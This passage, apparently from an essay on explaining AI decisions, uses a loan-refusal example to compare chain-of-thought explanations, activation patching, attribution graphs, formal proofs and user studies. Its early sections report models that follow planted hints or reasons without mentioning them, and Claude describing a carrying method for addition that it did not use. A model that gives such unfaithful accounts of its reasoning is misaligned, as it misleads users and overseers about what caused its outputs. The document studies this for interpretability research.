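*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) adds a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to medical questions. The hint may be right or wrong. The researchers record how often a model follows it and use a text-matching program to find explanations that refer to it. Including correct hints is useful because an unmentioned hint is especially hard to notice when the answer is right and the medical argument for it is sound.

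*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So (2026)* planted the hint in the chain of thought itself, by inserting a reason to leave out an obvious answer such as Einstein. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and others were outrageous, such as a hatred of humans. The planted reasons influenced the answers, but the models didn't disclose them. So a chain of thought can affect a model's answer even when the model leaves that influence out of its explanation to the user.

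### When a stated reason is only a justification

Suppose the lender uses a language model to review applications, and a manager adds a note to Vera's form saying that her application looks like one to refuse. The model refuses her and cites her missed payment and lack of a job. When someone removes the note and runs the model again, it approves her.

The stated reasons are true and may be good grounds for refusing a loan. On the reason conception, they would count as understanding if they gave the reader good reason to believe that she was a bad risk. But they offer only a justification for the refusal, not an explanation of why the model refused her rather than approving her. Both facts were also on the form when the model approved her, and the note made the difference.

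The stated reasons could still explain something else. If the model would have approved Vera despite the note had she never missed a payment, then the missed payment was also a cause of the refusal, and the stated reasoning gave a real cause but was incomplete. Most experiments with hints show only that the reasoning left something out, not that the reasons it gave had no effect.

The note might also have worked through the written reasoning, by leading the model to write an argument for refusal that then led it to refuse. The argument would then help explain how the model reached its verdict, and the note would explain why it argued for refusal instead of approval. A reader can judge from the text alone whether the reasons are good, but testing whether they affected the verdict requires changing the facts they cite, or the reasoning itself, and running the model again.

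## Experiments on internals: finding what caused an output

A language model's written reasons can leave out what produced its answer, but researchers with access to the network can look for the cause inside it. They can record any number the network computes on the way to an output, change it, and rerun the rest of the calculation. If a cause is something like a handle for changing its effect, as Lipton suggested, then causes are easier to study in a network than in most other things.

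A large network has an enormous number of internal values that researchers could change, and most of them mean nothing to a person. A list of every value would be a complete causal history of the output, but most of it wouldn't explain the output, just as the Big Bang is part of the causal history of a late essay but doesn't explain why the essay was late. Researchers need to find the few values that made a difference and describe them in terms people can follow.

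### Swapping one internal value

The basic experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores an internal value. She then runs it on another input, replacing the corresponding value with the stored one. If the output changes, that value made a difference to it.

We can try this on the lender's program if we suppose that it works in two steps. It first computes

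credit = 2 × job + savings

penalty = 2 × missed payment

and then approves the applicant if credit minus penalty is at least 1. The verdicts are the same as before. Vera differs from Tom only in having missed a payment, and from Ruth only in having no job.

| Run | Credit | Penalty | Credit − penalty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1 | 2 | −1 | refuse |
| Vera with Tom's penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
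| Vera with Tom's credit | 1 | 2 | −1 | refuse |
| Vera with Ruth's penalty | 1 | 2 | −1 | refuse |
| Vera with Ruth's credit | 3 | 2 | 1 | approve |

Vera gets the loan when Tom's penalty is patched in but not when his credit is, so the penalty accounts for the difference between their verdicts. With Ruth, patching in the credit gets Vera the loan and patching in the penalty doesn't. The applicant who supplies the stored value is therefore the foil. Vera could already have learned that the missed payment made the difference between her and Tom by changing the answers on her form. Patching also shows where in the program the missed payment has its effect, which is a step towards explaining *how* the program reached its verdict.

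Patching also separates the values a network uses from those it merely contains. Suppose the program keeps a spare copy of the savings answer for its records. Reading the copy would reveal who has savings, but overwriting it wouldn't change any verdict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three conditions from Harding (2023) for saying that a pattern of activity represents something: the pattern must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to mislead the network by patching the pattern in. The spare copy meets only the first condition. The penalty meets all three, since the program treats Vera with Tom's penalty as if she had never missed a payment.

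### Testing a proposed algorithm

Patching one value at a time doesn't show what the network's calculation as a whole does. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a test for this from the theory of causal abstraction, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail. Researchers propose a simple algorithm and say which part of the network carries out each step. They copy a value from the network's run on one input into its run on another, make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. The share of swaps for which they do is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

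The two-of-three rule can pass this test. Suppose someone proposes that the program counts how many of two things the applicant has, a job and savings, then adds one for a clean record and approves if the total is at least two. The program's credit would then have to represent the count, with 0 meaning neither, 1 or 2 meaning one of them, and 3 meaning both. In all 64 pairings of the eight kinds of applicant with a donor, the program and the algorithm give the same verdict when the donor's credit is swapped into the program and the donor's count into the algorithm. Swapping the penalties works equally well.

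A rival might propose that the program counts the job and the clean record first and adds savings at the end. This algorithm gives the same eight verdicts, but no value in the program carries that count. If we give an applicant with nothing in her favour the count from a donor who has a job and a clean record but no savings, the rival algorithm approves her. The program doesn't, whether we give her the donor's credit (2 − 2 = 0) or the donor's penalty (0 − 0 = 0), and swapping both would also copy the donor's savings answer. The swap test can therefore distinguish two accounts that nobody could tell apart by changing the application form.

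This softens the earlier criticism of the two-of-three rule. The rule is still false as a list of the program's operations, but it correctly describes how the program's parts affect one another if we ignore the difference between a credit of 1 and a credit of 2, which never affects a verdict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter and require the intermediate values in an explanation to closely match the network's own values at each layer. They also hold that how precise an explanation should be depends on its intended use. The count is enough for a loan officer who wants to predict verdicts, but an engineer who plans to raise the cut-off needs to know about the points.

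In a real network, a step of the algorithm seldom corresponds to a single value. Researchers therefore have a computer search for a mathematical translation of a layer's activity into new coordinates, where one group of numbers represents the step. They make the swap in those coordinates and translate the result back. Geiger and colleagues used only linear translations, which are roughly rotations. Whether researchers allow more flexible translations matters a great deal.

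### Building an attribution graph

To use causal abstraction, someone must first propose an algorithm. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, developed a method for cases in which nobody has a good guess at the algorithm. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

A model like Claude consists mainly of neuron layers, which process information at each word, and attention layers, which move information between words. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for the neurons, made of units called features. They train it to reproduce the neuron layers' output with few features active at once. People can then read the passages where a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

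For a small 18-layer model, the best version of the substitute predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for the remaining error and hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the outputs match exactly. They stress that matching outputs don't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism.

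The researchers then draw an attribution graph, in which lines connect each active feature to the later features and possible outputs it affects. The strength of a line is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by a weight. A later feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of the lines leading to it, much as the lender's score is a sum of weighted answers. A full graph can have millions of lines. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so the researchers also group related features by hand.

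The graph doesn't show why the attention layers moved information from one word to another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. When the small model abbreviated the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have hardly any influence on the rest of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its influence came mainly through the attention patterns.

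### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using 30 million features. Their first example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas before answering. Claude might have done something similar, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

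In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for capitals to activate features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, alongside this two-step route.

Since the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, and Claude completed the sentence about Dallas with "Sacramento".

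The swap gives the kind of explanation Lipton wanted, because it shows what made the difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento". "The Texas features" also describes the cause far better than "unit 212 was active". The labels are still rough. One of the Texas features is active mainly in passages about the state's law and government, which has little to do with its role here.

Some agreement between the graph and the experiments is weaker evidence than it seems. The procedure holds activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's words. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

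Two other cases involve steps that don't appear in the prompt. Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". In the other case, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

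Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for these they say they have found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The cases show that people can sometimes learn what caused an output, but the method will probably fail on a new prompt that a user picks. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone draw such graphs for several openly available models.

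### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 using two groups of features, rather than by carrying the one as schoolchildren do. One group estimated the size of the answer and included a feature for sums near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

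The researchers also asked Claude how it had got the answer, and it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so Claude hadn't used the school method this time either. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add by a separate process.

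Claude's account gives a good reason to believe that 36 plus 59 is 95, because anyone can check it, but a user who took it as an explanation of Claude's answer would be wrong about the cause. In experiments with planted hints, a model's stated reasons usually omit something that influenced its answer, but here they describe a whole procedure that the researchers found no sign of.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude had not been asked for a sum. One case was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to supply the year. The journal began around 1960, so a volume's year is roughly 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's answer changed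 from 1995 to 1998.

This finding gives some understanding on the unification conception as well as the causal one. Someone who knew only the outputs would have no reason to group a sum, a star table and a bibliography together. They share part of their mechanism, and the experiment on the journal shows that the shared part helps produce the output in that case.

### Circuits and Lipton's tests

The Dallas case passes Lipton's tests much as his everyday examples do. People knew that Claude said "Austin" before they knew about the Texas step, so knowing the output is different from understanding why Claude gave it.

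The circuit also explains the output even though nobody knows why training produced that circuit. According to Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, models learn their own strategies during training, which start out inscrutable to the developers. We can still ask why Claude has both a two-step route and a shortcut, and why it doesn't carry the one. But if the why regress is harmless, we don't need those answers to understand why Claude said "Austin".

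The explanation is self-evidencing too. The researchers drew the graph by working back from the word "Austin", so the answer is part of their evidence for the steps that explain it. That is no worse than inferring Rex's misbehaviour from the disembowelled bear, and they have the Sacramento experiment as further evidence. But if Lipton had kept two dogs, he couldn't have told from the stuffing on the floor which one to blame. Several critics think that research on circuits often has the same problem, because the evidence fits more than one explanation.

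### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried to explain the network in two ways.

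One way was to look for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85 perfect ones. They then interpreted the units of each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit consistent with the units' activity. The other way was to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network where it passes the swap test perfectly. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 such placements, with some for each.

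They repeated the search in many other small networks. Fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. Larger networks had more of both. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but they reasonably want anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

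Part of the problem may come from redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input, a 0 or a 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are equally small, so a preference for small circuits doesn't help to choose between them. Researchers can learn more by changing one unit while leaving the other in place. If the input is 1 and they set A to 0, the output stays at 1 because of B, but someone who thought only A caused the output would have expected 0. Only an account that includes both units correctly predicts the result of every such experiment.

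The two units are like two foxes in Lipton's rabbit example, where neither makes a difference by itself but having at least one of them does. Many of the 85 circuits may likewise be overlapping parts of one redundant network rather than real rivals. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, because the swap test already involves changing internal values. The count is a coarser version of the lender's points, but neither algorithm is obviously a coarser version of the other, since both consist of logic gates.

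Méloux and colleagues suggest that users who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. De Regt could agree, since he thinks understanding is a skill that doesn't require a true theory. Uniqueness matters more on the causal conception, because a user who has one of several conflicting explanations, and no evidence that favours it over the others, doesn't yet know what caused the output.

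Ayonrinde and Jaburi still maintain that one account is correct, the one that gives the sequence of computations the network actually carries out over its learned representations. They may be right, but researchers can't tell from this which of their simplified accounts matches that sequence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, in reply to realists in general, that they still need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

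### Translations that fit anything

Sutter and colleagues have a more sweeping objection to causal abstraction. They prove that if researchers may use any translation, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer's activity is different for every input and that every output is reachable from every layer. They argue that real networks come close to satisfying these assumptions.

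The lender example shows roughly why this happens. Suppose the lender's program did no arithmetic, but stored the applicant's row number in the eight-row table and looked up the verdict. A translator with a big enough codebook could turn Vera's row 6 into "one of job and savings, and a missed payment", change the "one" to "both", and translate the result back into row 8, which the lender approves. The swap test would succeed every time, even for the rival algorithm that counts the job and the clean record first, because the codebook supplies a count that the program never computes.

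Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, untrained models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on swaps held out for testing.

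One response is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. If a simple translation works on a trained network but fails on an untrained one, that is decent evidence that the network has learned something like the algorithm. In one of the larger Pythia models, linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But other researchers have found concepts that networks seem to store in more complicated ways, which linear translations could miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

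Their theorem doesn't apply directly to the Dallas case, where nobody searched for a translation that would make a chosen algorithm succeed. But the features used there do rest on an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using sparse autoencoders, a closely related tool, means accepting the theory that only a few features are active at a time and that networks store them linearly. Where that theory is false, the features may be a poor guide to the network.

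### A dead salmon in the scanner

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

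*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on networks has a similar problem. Several methods, including saliency maps, searches for circuits, and sparse autoencoders, find plausible structure even in networks with random weights. The paper also cites work by Aswal and others in 2026 on models that reason in internal values instead of written words. Researchers had proposed explanations of how these values shape the models' answers, but the values often turned out not to cause the answers.

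The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and see whether the real one does better. In one experiment, the researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Every probe did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, presumably because the words of a review reveal much about its verdict even after a random network has scrambled them.

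Some findings hold up under this comparison. In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activity when it read their names. The names alone carried a good deal of geographical information, and passing them through random layers lost some of it. The trained layers added a little, and by the end of the network the probes did clearly better with them than with the random ones. So the model had learned some geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

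Beating a random network is still a weak test, according to the paper. It can show that training produced something without showing which of two explanations is right. It also wouldn't suit the Dallas case, because an untrained copy of Claude wouldn't answer "Austin", leaving nothing to explain. A fairer control there would be to activate unrelated features just as strongly and count how often Claude answers "Sacramento". It would be surprising if that happened often, which is why the swap is better evidence for the Texas step than the graph that suggested it.

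## Mathematical proofs that a model's output had to follow

A mathematical proof about a network can cover every possible case, while experiments cover only the inputs and swaps that researchers try. Such proofs are possible because a trained model is itself a piece of mathematics. If the lender's program involves no randomness and nobody retrains it, it can give only one verdict on a given form. The necessity conception has trouble with events that didn't have to happen, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, but it should handle the program's verdicts better.

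### Facts that force a refusal

Vera has savings, a missed payment and no job. The lender refused her, and some of those facts were enough to force the refusal by themselves. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) gives the usual definition of such a set. Suppose that a model f gives the output c for an input v. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = c

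and it is minimal if it stops being sufficient when we remove any feature from it.

We can test each set of Vera's answers by looking for an applicant who shares those answers but got the loan. It is enough to check Tom, who differs from Vera only in having a clean record, and Ruth, who differs from her only in having a job.

| Answers shared with Vera | Approved applicant who shares them | Sufficient? |
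|---|---|---|
| No job | Tom | no |
| Savings | Tom, Ruth | no |
| Missed payment | Ruth | no |
| No job, savings | Tom | no |
| Savings, missed payment | Ruth | no |
| No job, missed payment | nobody | yes, and minimal |
| All three | nobody | yes, but not minimal |

With no job and a missed payment, the score is savings − 2, which is at most −1. That is below the cut-off of 1, so the model must refuse. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes a minimal set like this as one that "necessarily implies" the classification while none of its proper subsets does. All three facts together also guarantee the refusal, but a minimal set leaves out savings because they aren't needed for the guarantee, just as the magician's spell isn't needed to dissolve the salt.

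Tom and Ruth are also the two counterfactual explanations that Vera could have received. This is because a sufficient set must include at least one feature from every change that would have reversed the verdict. Otherwise, we could make that change while holding the set fixed, and the verdict would flip. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) relies on this duality to study only the sufficient sets.

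An applicant with no job, no savings and a missed payment has three minimal sufficient sets, because any two of her answers force a refusal. A single set shows that the refusal had to happen, but not what would have prevented it. If she saw only one, she might wrongly conclude that changing one answer in it would have got her the loan.

### From decision diagrams to solvers

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced an early version of the method in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, with a refused loan among their motivating examples. They worked with classifiers that calculate a probability and return yes if it is high enough. They converted each classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives exactly the same outputs, and read the explanations off the diagram. One of their example classifiers decides university admissions from four features.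 It admits every applicant who has work experience and good grades, even one who failed the entrance exam and had applied before.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, extended the idea to any model that can be written as a set of logical or numerical constraints, including some neural networks. Their procedure starts with all of a person's answers and tries dropping each one in turn. For Vera, we might first drop savings and have a program called a solver search for an approved applicant with no job and a missed payment. It finds none, so savings can be left out. Dropping her lack of a job would allow an approved applicant like Ruth, and dropping her missed payment would allow one like Tom, so both of those answers must be kept.

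This always ends with a minimal set, but not necessarily the smallest one. When there are several minimal sets, the order in which we try the answers determines which one we get. For the applicant with nothing in her favour, trying savings first leaves the lack of a job and the missed payment, while trying the missed payment first leaves the lack of a job and the lack of savings.

### Savings and the case against Shapley values

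Vera's savings are in no minimal sufficient set, but their Shapley value is +1/6. Joao Marques-Silva has based a general criticism of Shapley values on this kind of mismatch. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives an example with three features, in which the third belongs to no minimal sufficient set and to no minimal change that would alter the output. Any sufficient set that includes the third feature is still sufficient without it. By Occam's razor, the argument goes, there is no reason to mention that feature in an explanation.

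A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure something different. The minimal set contains the facts that guaranteed the refusal, which did not include her savings. The Shapley value measures how much learning about her savings raises her chance of approval, averaged over the orders in which we might learn her answers, and that average is 1/6. Occam's razor removes savings only if we have already decided that an explanation should guarantee the output.

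A different baseline, such as Tom alone, would also reduce the savings score to zero. In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) had already combined Shapley values with counterfactuals in a method that adapts the scores to a user's preferences and beliefs.

The reply defends the mathematics, but it doesn't justify reading +1/6 as a sign that savings affected Vera's verdict. Scores built from the minimal sets avoid this problem. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes such scores, which would be exactly zero for Vera's savings.

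### What a guarantee costs

For a linear rule, it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient, even when there are three thousand features. We fix the features in the set, give every other feature the value most favourable to the applicant, and add up the score. If the score is still below the cut-off, the set guarantees a refusal. Ignatiev and colleagues note that explanations also come directly from decision trees. Converting a classifier into a decision diagram can be much harder. Shih and colleagues prove that the conversion is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, which are among the simplest probabilistic classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case.

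In a neural network, changing one input can alter the effect of another, so a solver can't choose the most favourable values one by one. It has to search over the inputs together, and repeat the search for every feature the procedure tests for removal. Finding the *smallest* sufficient set is harder, since the number of these searches can grow exponentially. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) gives further proofs that finding small sufficient sets in networks is hard.

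*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation these proofs require by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network gives a range of outputs that is certain to include the original network's output. If every output in that range leads to the same verdict, the proof also holds for the original network.

Researchers have also begun to prove properties of circuits, the parts of a network thought to produce a particular behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) joined each circuit to a copy of the full network, fed both the same input, and used a solver to prove that their outputs stayed close for every input in a region around some chosen images. They compared these circuits with others that had passed only a test on sampled images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the proof-based search took about 50 minutes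 per circuit, while sampling took a quarter of a second. But only 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling stayed close to the full network throughout the region. On another dataset, TaxiNet, the figure was 9.5 per cent.

These are small image networks of the kind used in solver competitions, and Hadad and colleagues say the solvers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. So as of 2026, a user of a large commercial model could not expect such a guarantee.

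Proof also doesn't establish which circuit is the real one. One of their toy networks takes two inputs and computes the second by combining six parts. One part, which copies the second input, is enough on its own. Two other parts also give the right answer together, and neither can be left out. A proof can certify both circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that formal methods certify behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit.

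### Shorter proofs and better understanding

A proof can also concern a model's overall performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and report the largest. Each network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with a single attention layer. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

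There are nearly 17 million possible sequences, so a computer can prove how accurate a network is by trying them all. This proof gives the exact accuracy, but it is very long and requires no understanding of how the network works. The researchers wanted to know whether understanding the mechanism would allow a shorter proof. They found that the networks' attention to a number increases about 3.4 times with each step up in its size, and that the networks then copy the number they attend to.

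They used this and other facts about the networks' structure to prove a lower limit on accuracy in 102 ways. In one, they only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers, because if the network is right about all such sequences related to a given one, it must be right about that one too. Shorter proofs replaced more of the checking with knowledge of the mechanism.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
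|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| One of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column roughly measures how much of the network's behaviour a proof leaves to calculation. Proofs that left less to calculation were generally shorter, which is partly to be expected because they should need fewer calculations. A comparison between proofs of the same length seems to me better evidence. The guarantee in the last row falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent without a trick that uses knowledge of which parts of the network barely vary. Guarantees were also better for networks that more closely matched the researchers' simplified description.

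The guarantees got weaker because real networks deviate slightly from any simple description. Gross and colleagues didn't know how these deviations combined, so they had to assume the worst possible combination. They also admit that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

A follow-up paper by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied 100 networks trained to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in conflicting ways. The paper proposed a new explanation, based on a symmetry. If an idealised network has this symmetry and gets one pair of reorderings right, it gets every pair right, so only one pair needs checking. The proof then bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one.

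For 45 of the networks, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, in about a third of the time it took to try every pair. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. When the researchers examined these failures, they discovered that many of the networks didn't fit their explanation. Neither earlier explanation gave a useful guarantee for any network.

Wu and colleagues also repeated an earlier team's interventions on a network that the team's explanation couldn't fit, and the results still seemed to support the explanation. A successful proof was therefore better evidence for an explanation than those interventions. A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation, since it may have failed only because the mathematicians made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

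Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, assessed several interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science. They judged compact proofs promising, partly because other methods often neglect simplicity. Jaburi had worked on the proofs about reorderings, so their judgment isn't independent, but the reasoning is sensible. A proof's length measures an explanation's simplicity, and the strength of the proof's guarantee separately measures accuracy, whereas a swap test measures only how well an explanation fits.

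People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct them from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activity of many layers into a shared set of features. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the errors were too large for any useful guarantee about the whole model, although guarantees for single layers were possible. Much of the error came from features that affect the same neuron at once. The researchers could train crosscoders with less of this interaction, but they present the method as a route to proofs about large models that is not yet practical.

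### Necessity given the weights

Vera's refusal had to happen only given the program's weights. If training had given a missed payment a weight of 0, she would have scored 1 and got the loan. Räz points out that people can ask for contrasts between models as well as between inputs. For example, Vera could ask why this model refused her when another would have approved her, but she couldn't answer that from any sufficient set for one model.

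This is a serious gap by Lange's standard, under which only necessary facts can make other facts necessary, because the weights could have been different. A sufficient set therefore satisfies a weaker version of the necessity conception, under which it is enough to see that the fact had to be so given certain other facts. That may be all that someone asking about this program wants.

The weaker version brings back the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. If the lender approved an applicant who has no job, it follows that she has savings and a clean record, but the approval doesn't explain why she has savings. Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, trace the point to an example from Aristotle. Planets don't twinkle, and heavenly bodies that don't twinkle are near, so the planets are near. The argument is valid, but it reverses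 cause and effect, since the planets' nearness explains why they don't twinkle. Sufficient sets avoid the problem by always going from inputs to output. That direction comes from our knowledge of how programs run, since logic alone would allow either.

They also do not show how the program computed its output. The two-of-three rule has the same sufficient sets as the weighted sum, because the sets depend only on which output each input gets.

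### Proofs that nobody can follow

Vera learns a little more from a solver than we would learn about the bridge from Salmon's oracle, because the solver identifies which of her answers forced the refusal. With the lending rule, she can confirm this by doing the subtraction herself, but if the model is a large network, she has to rely on the solver's result. She then knows that the refusal had to happen but doesn't *see* that it had to, like the student who knows on good authority that Newton's laws entail Kepler's.

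Trying all 17 million sequences has the same defect on a larger scale. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) raises a similar objection to an earlier study of a network that does arithmetic, in which researchers described part of the network by listing its behaviour on every input. That description was as large as the part itself, so it gave little insight.

Short proofs are better, though even two million calculations are far too many for people to read line by line. The proofs about the largest of four numbers have two parts: a general argument, written by people, that a certain program never overstates a network's accuracy, and a record of running that program on the network's weights. People can follow the argument, which can give them understanding on the necessity conception, for example by showing why sequences with three different numbers are enough. The calculations give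 them only a good reason to believe the result.

### What a proof leaves open about borrowers

A proof that the program had to refuse Vera is not evidence that she would have failed to repay, because the same proof would be valid even if the lender had chosen the weights at random.

A proof about accuracy can go further and show that a network gives right answers. Gross and colleagues could prove this only because mathematics determines which of four numbers is the largest. A lender can't do the same for loan decisions, because an application form doesn't determine whether the applicant will repay. The lender could prove that its program agrees with 95 per cent of its old records, but a borrower who loses her job next month could still default on a loan that the program had to approve.

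## Experiments with users: feeling that one understands, and being able to show it

Even a short proof gives understanding only to someone who can follow it, and the same is true of saliency maps, circuits and refusal letters. Researchers have to test users to find out whether they understand an explanation of a model.

Suppose the lender tells Vera that it refused her because she had missed a payment and had no job. A researcher could describe another applicant and ask her to predict the lender's decision, a test known as forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, he would ask what the lender would have decided if Vera had had a job. He could also show her a bad decision and see whether she notices that it is bad, or ask her to rate her understanding on a scale from 1 to 7.

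Ratings are common and easy to collect. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many medical studies that measured understanding by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable". At least one study went further by having participants name the three factors that had most influenced a cancer diagnosis.

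Prediction tests can also mislead. LIME's charts include the model's predicted probability, so a participant who can see the chart can read off the answer. Participants can also ignore the explanation and give the answer they think is true, which matches the model's prediction whenever they and the model are both right. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent both. In forward simulation, they explained one set of cases and tested people on another. They also made sure that the model was wrong on half of the cases.

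### People who could see the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and people either saw its weights or were given it as a black box. Both models gave the same predictions for typical apartments, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

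In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, even worse than people who saw no weights, though the researchers made this comparison only after looking at the results. Eight features may already be too many for most people to keep track of.

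Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. The model's estimates were better than the participants' own, but people who saw its two weights followed it no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box. The model also added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

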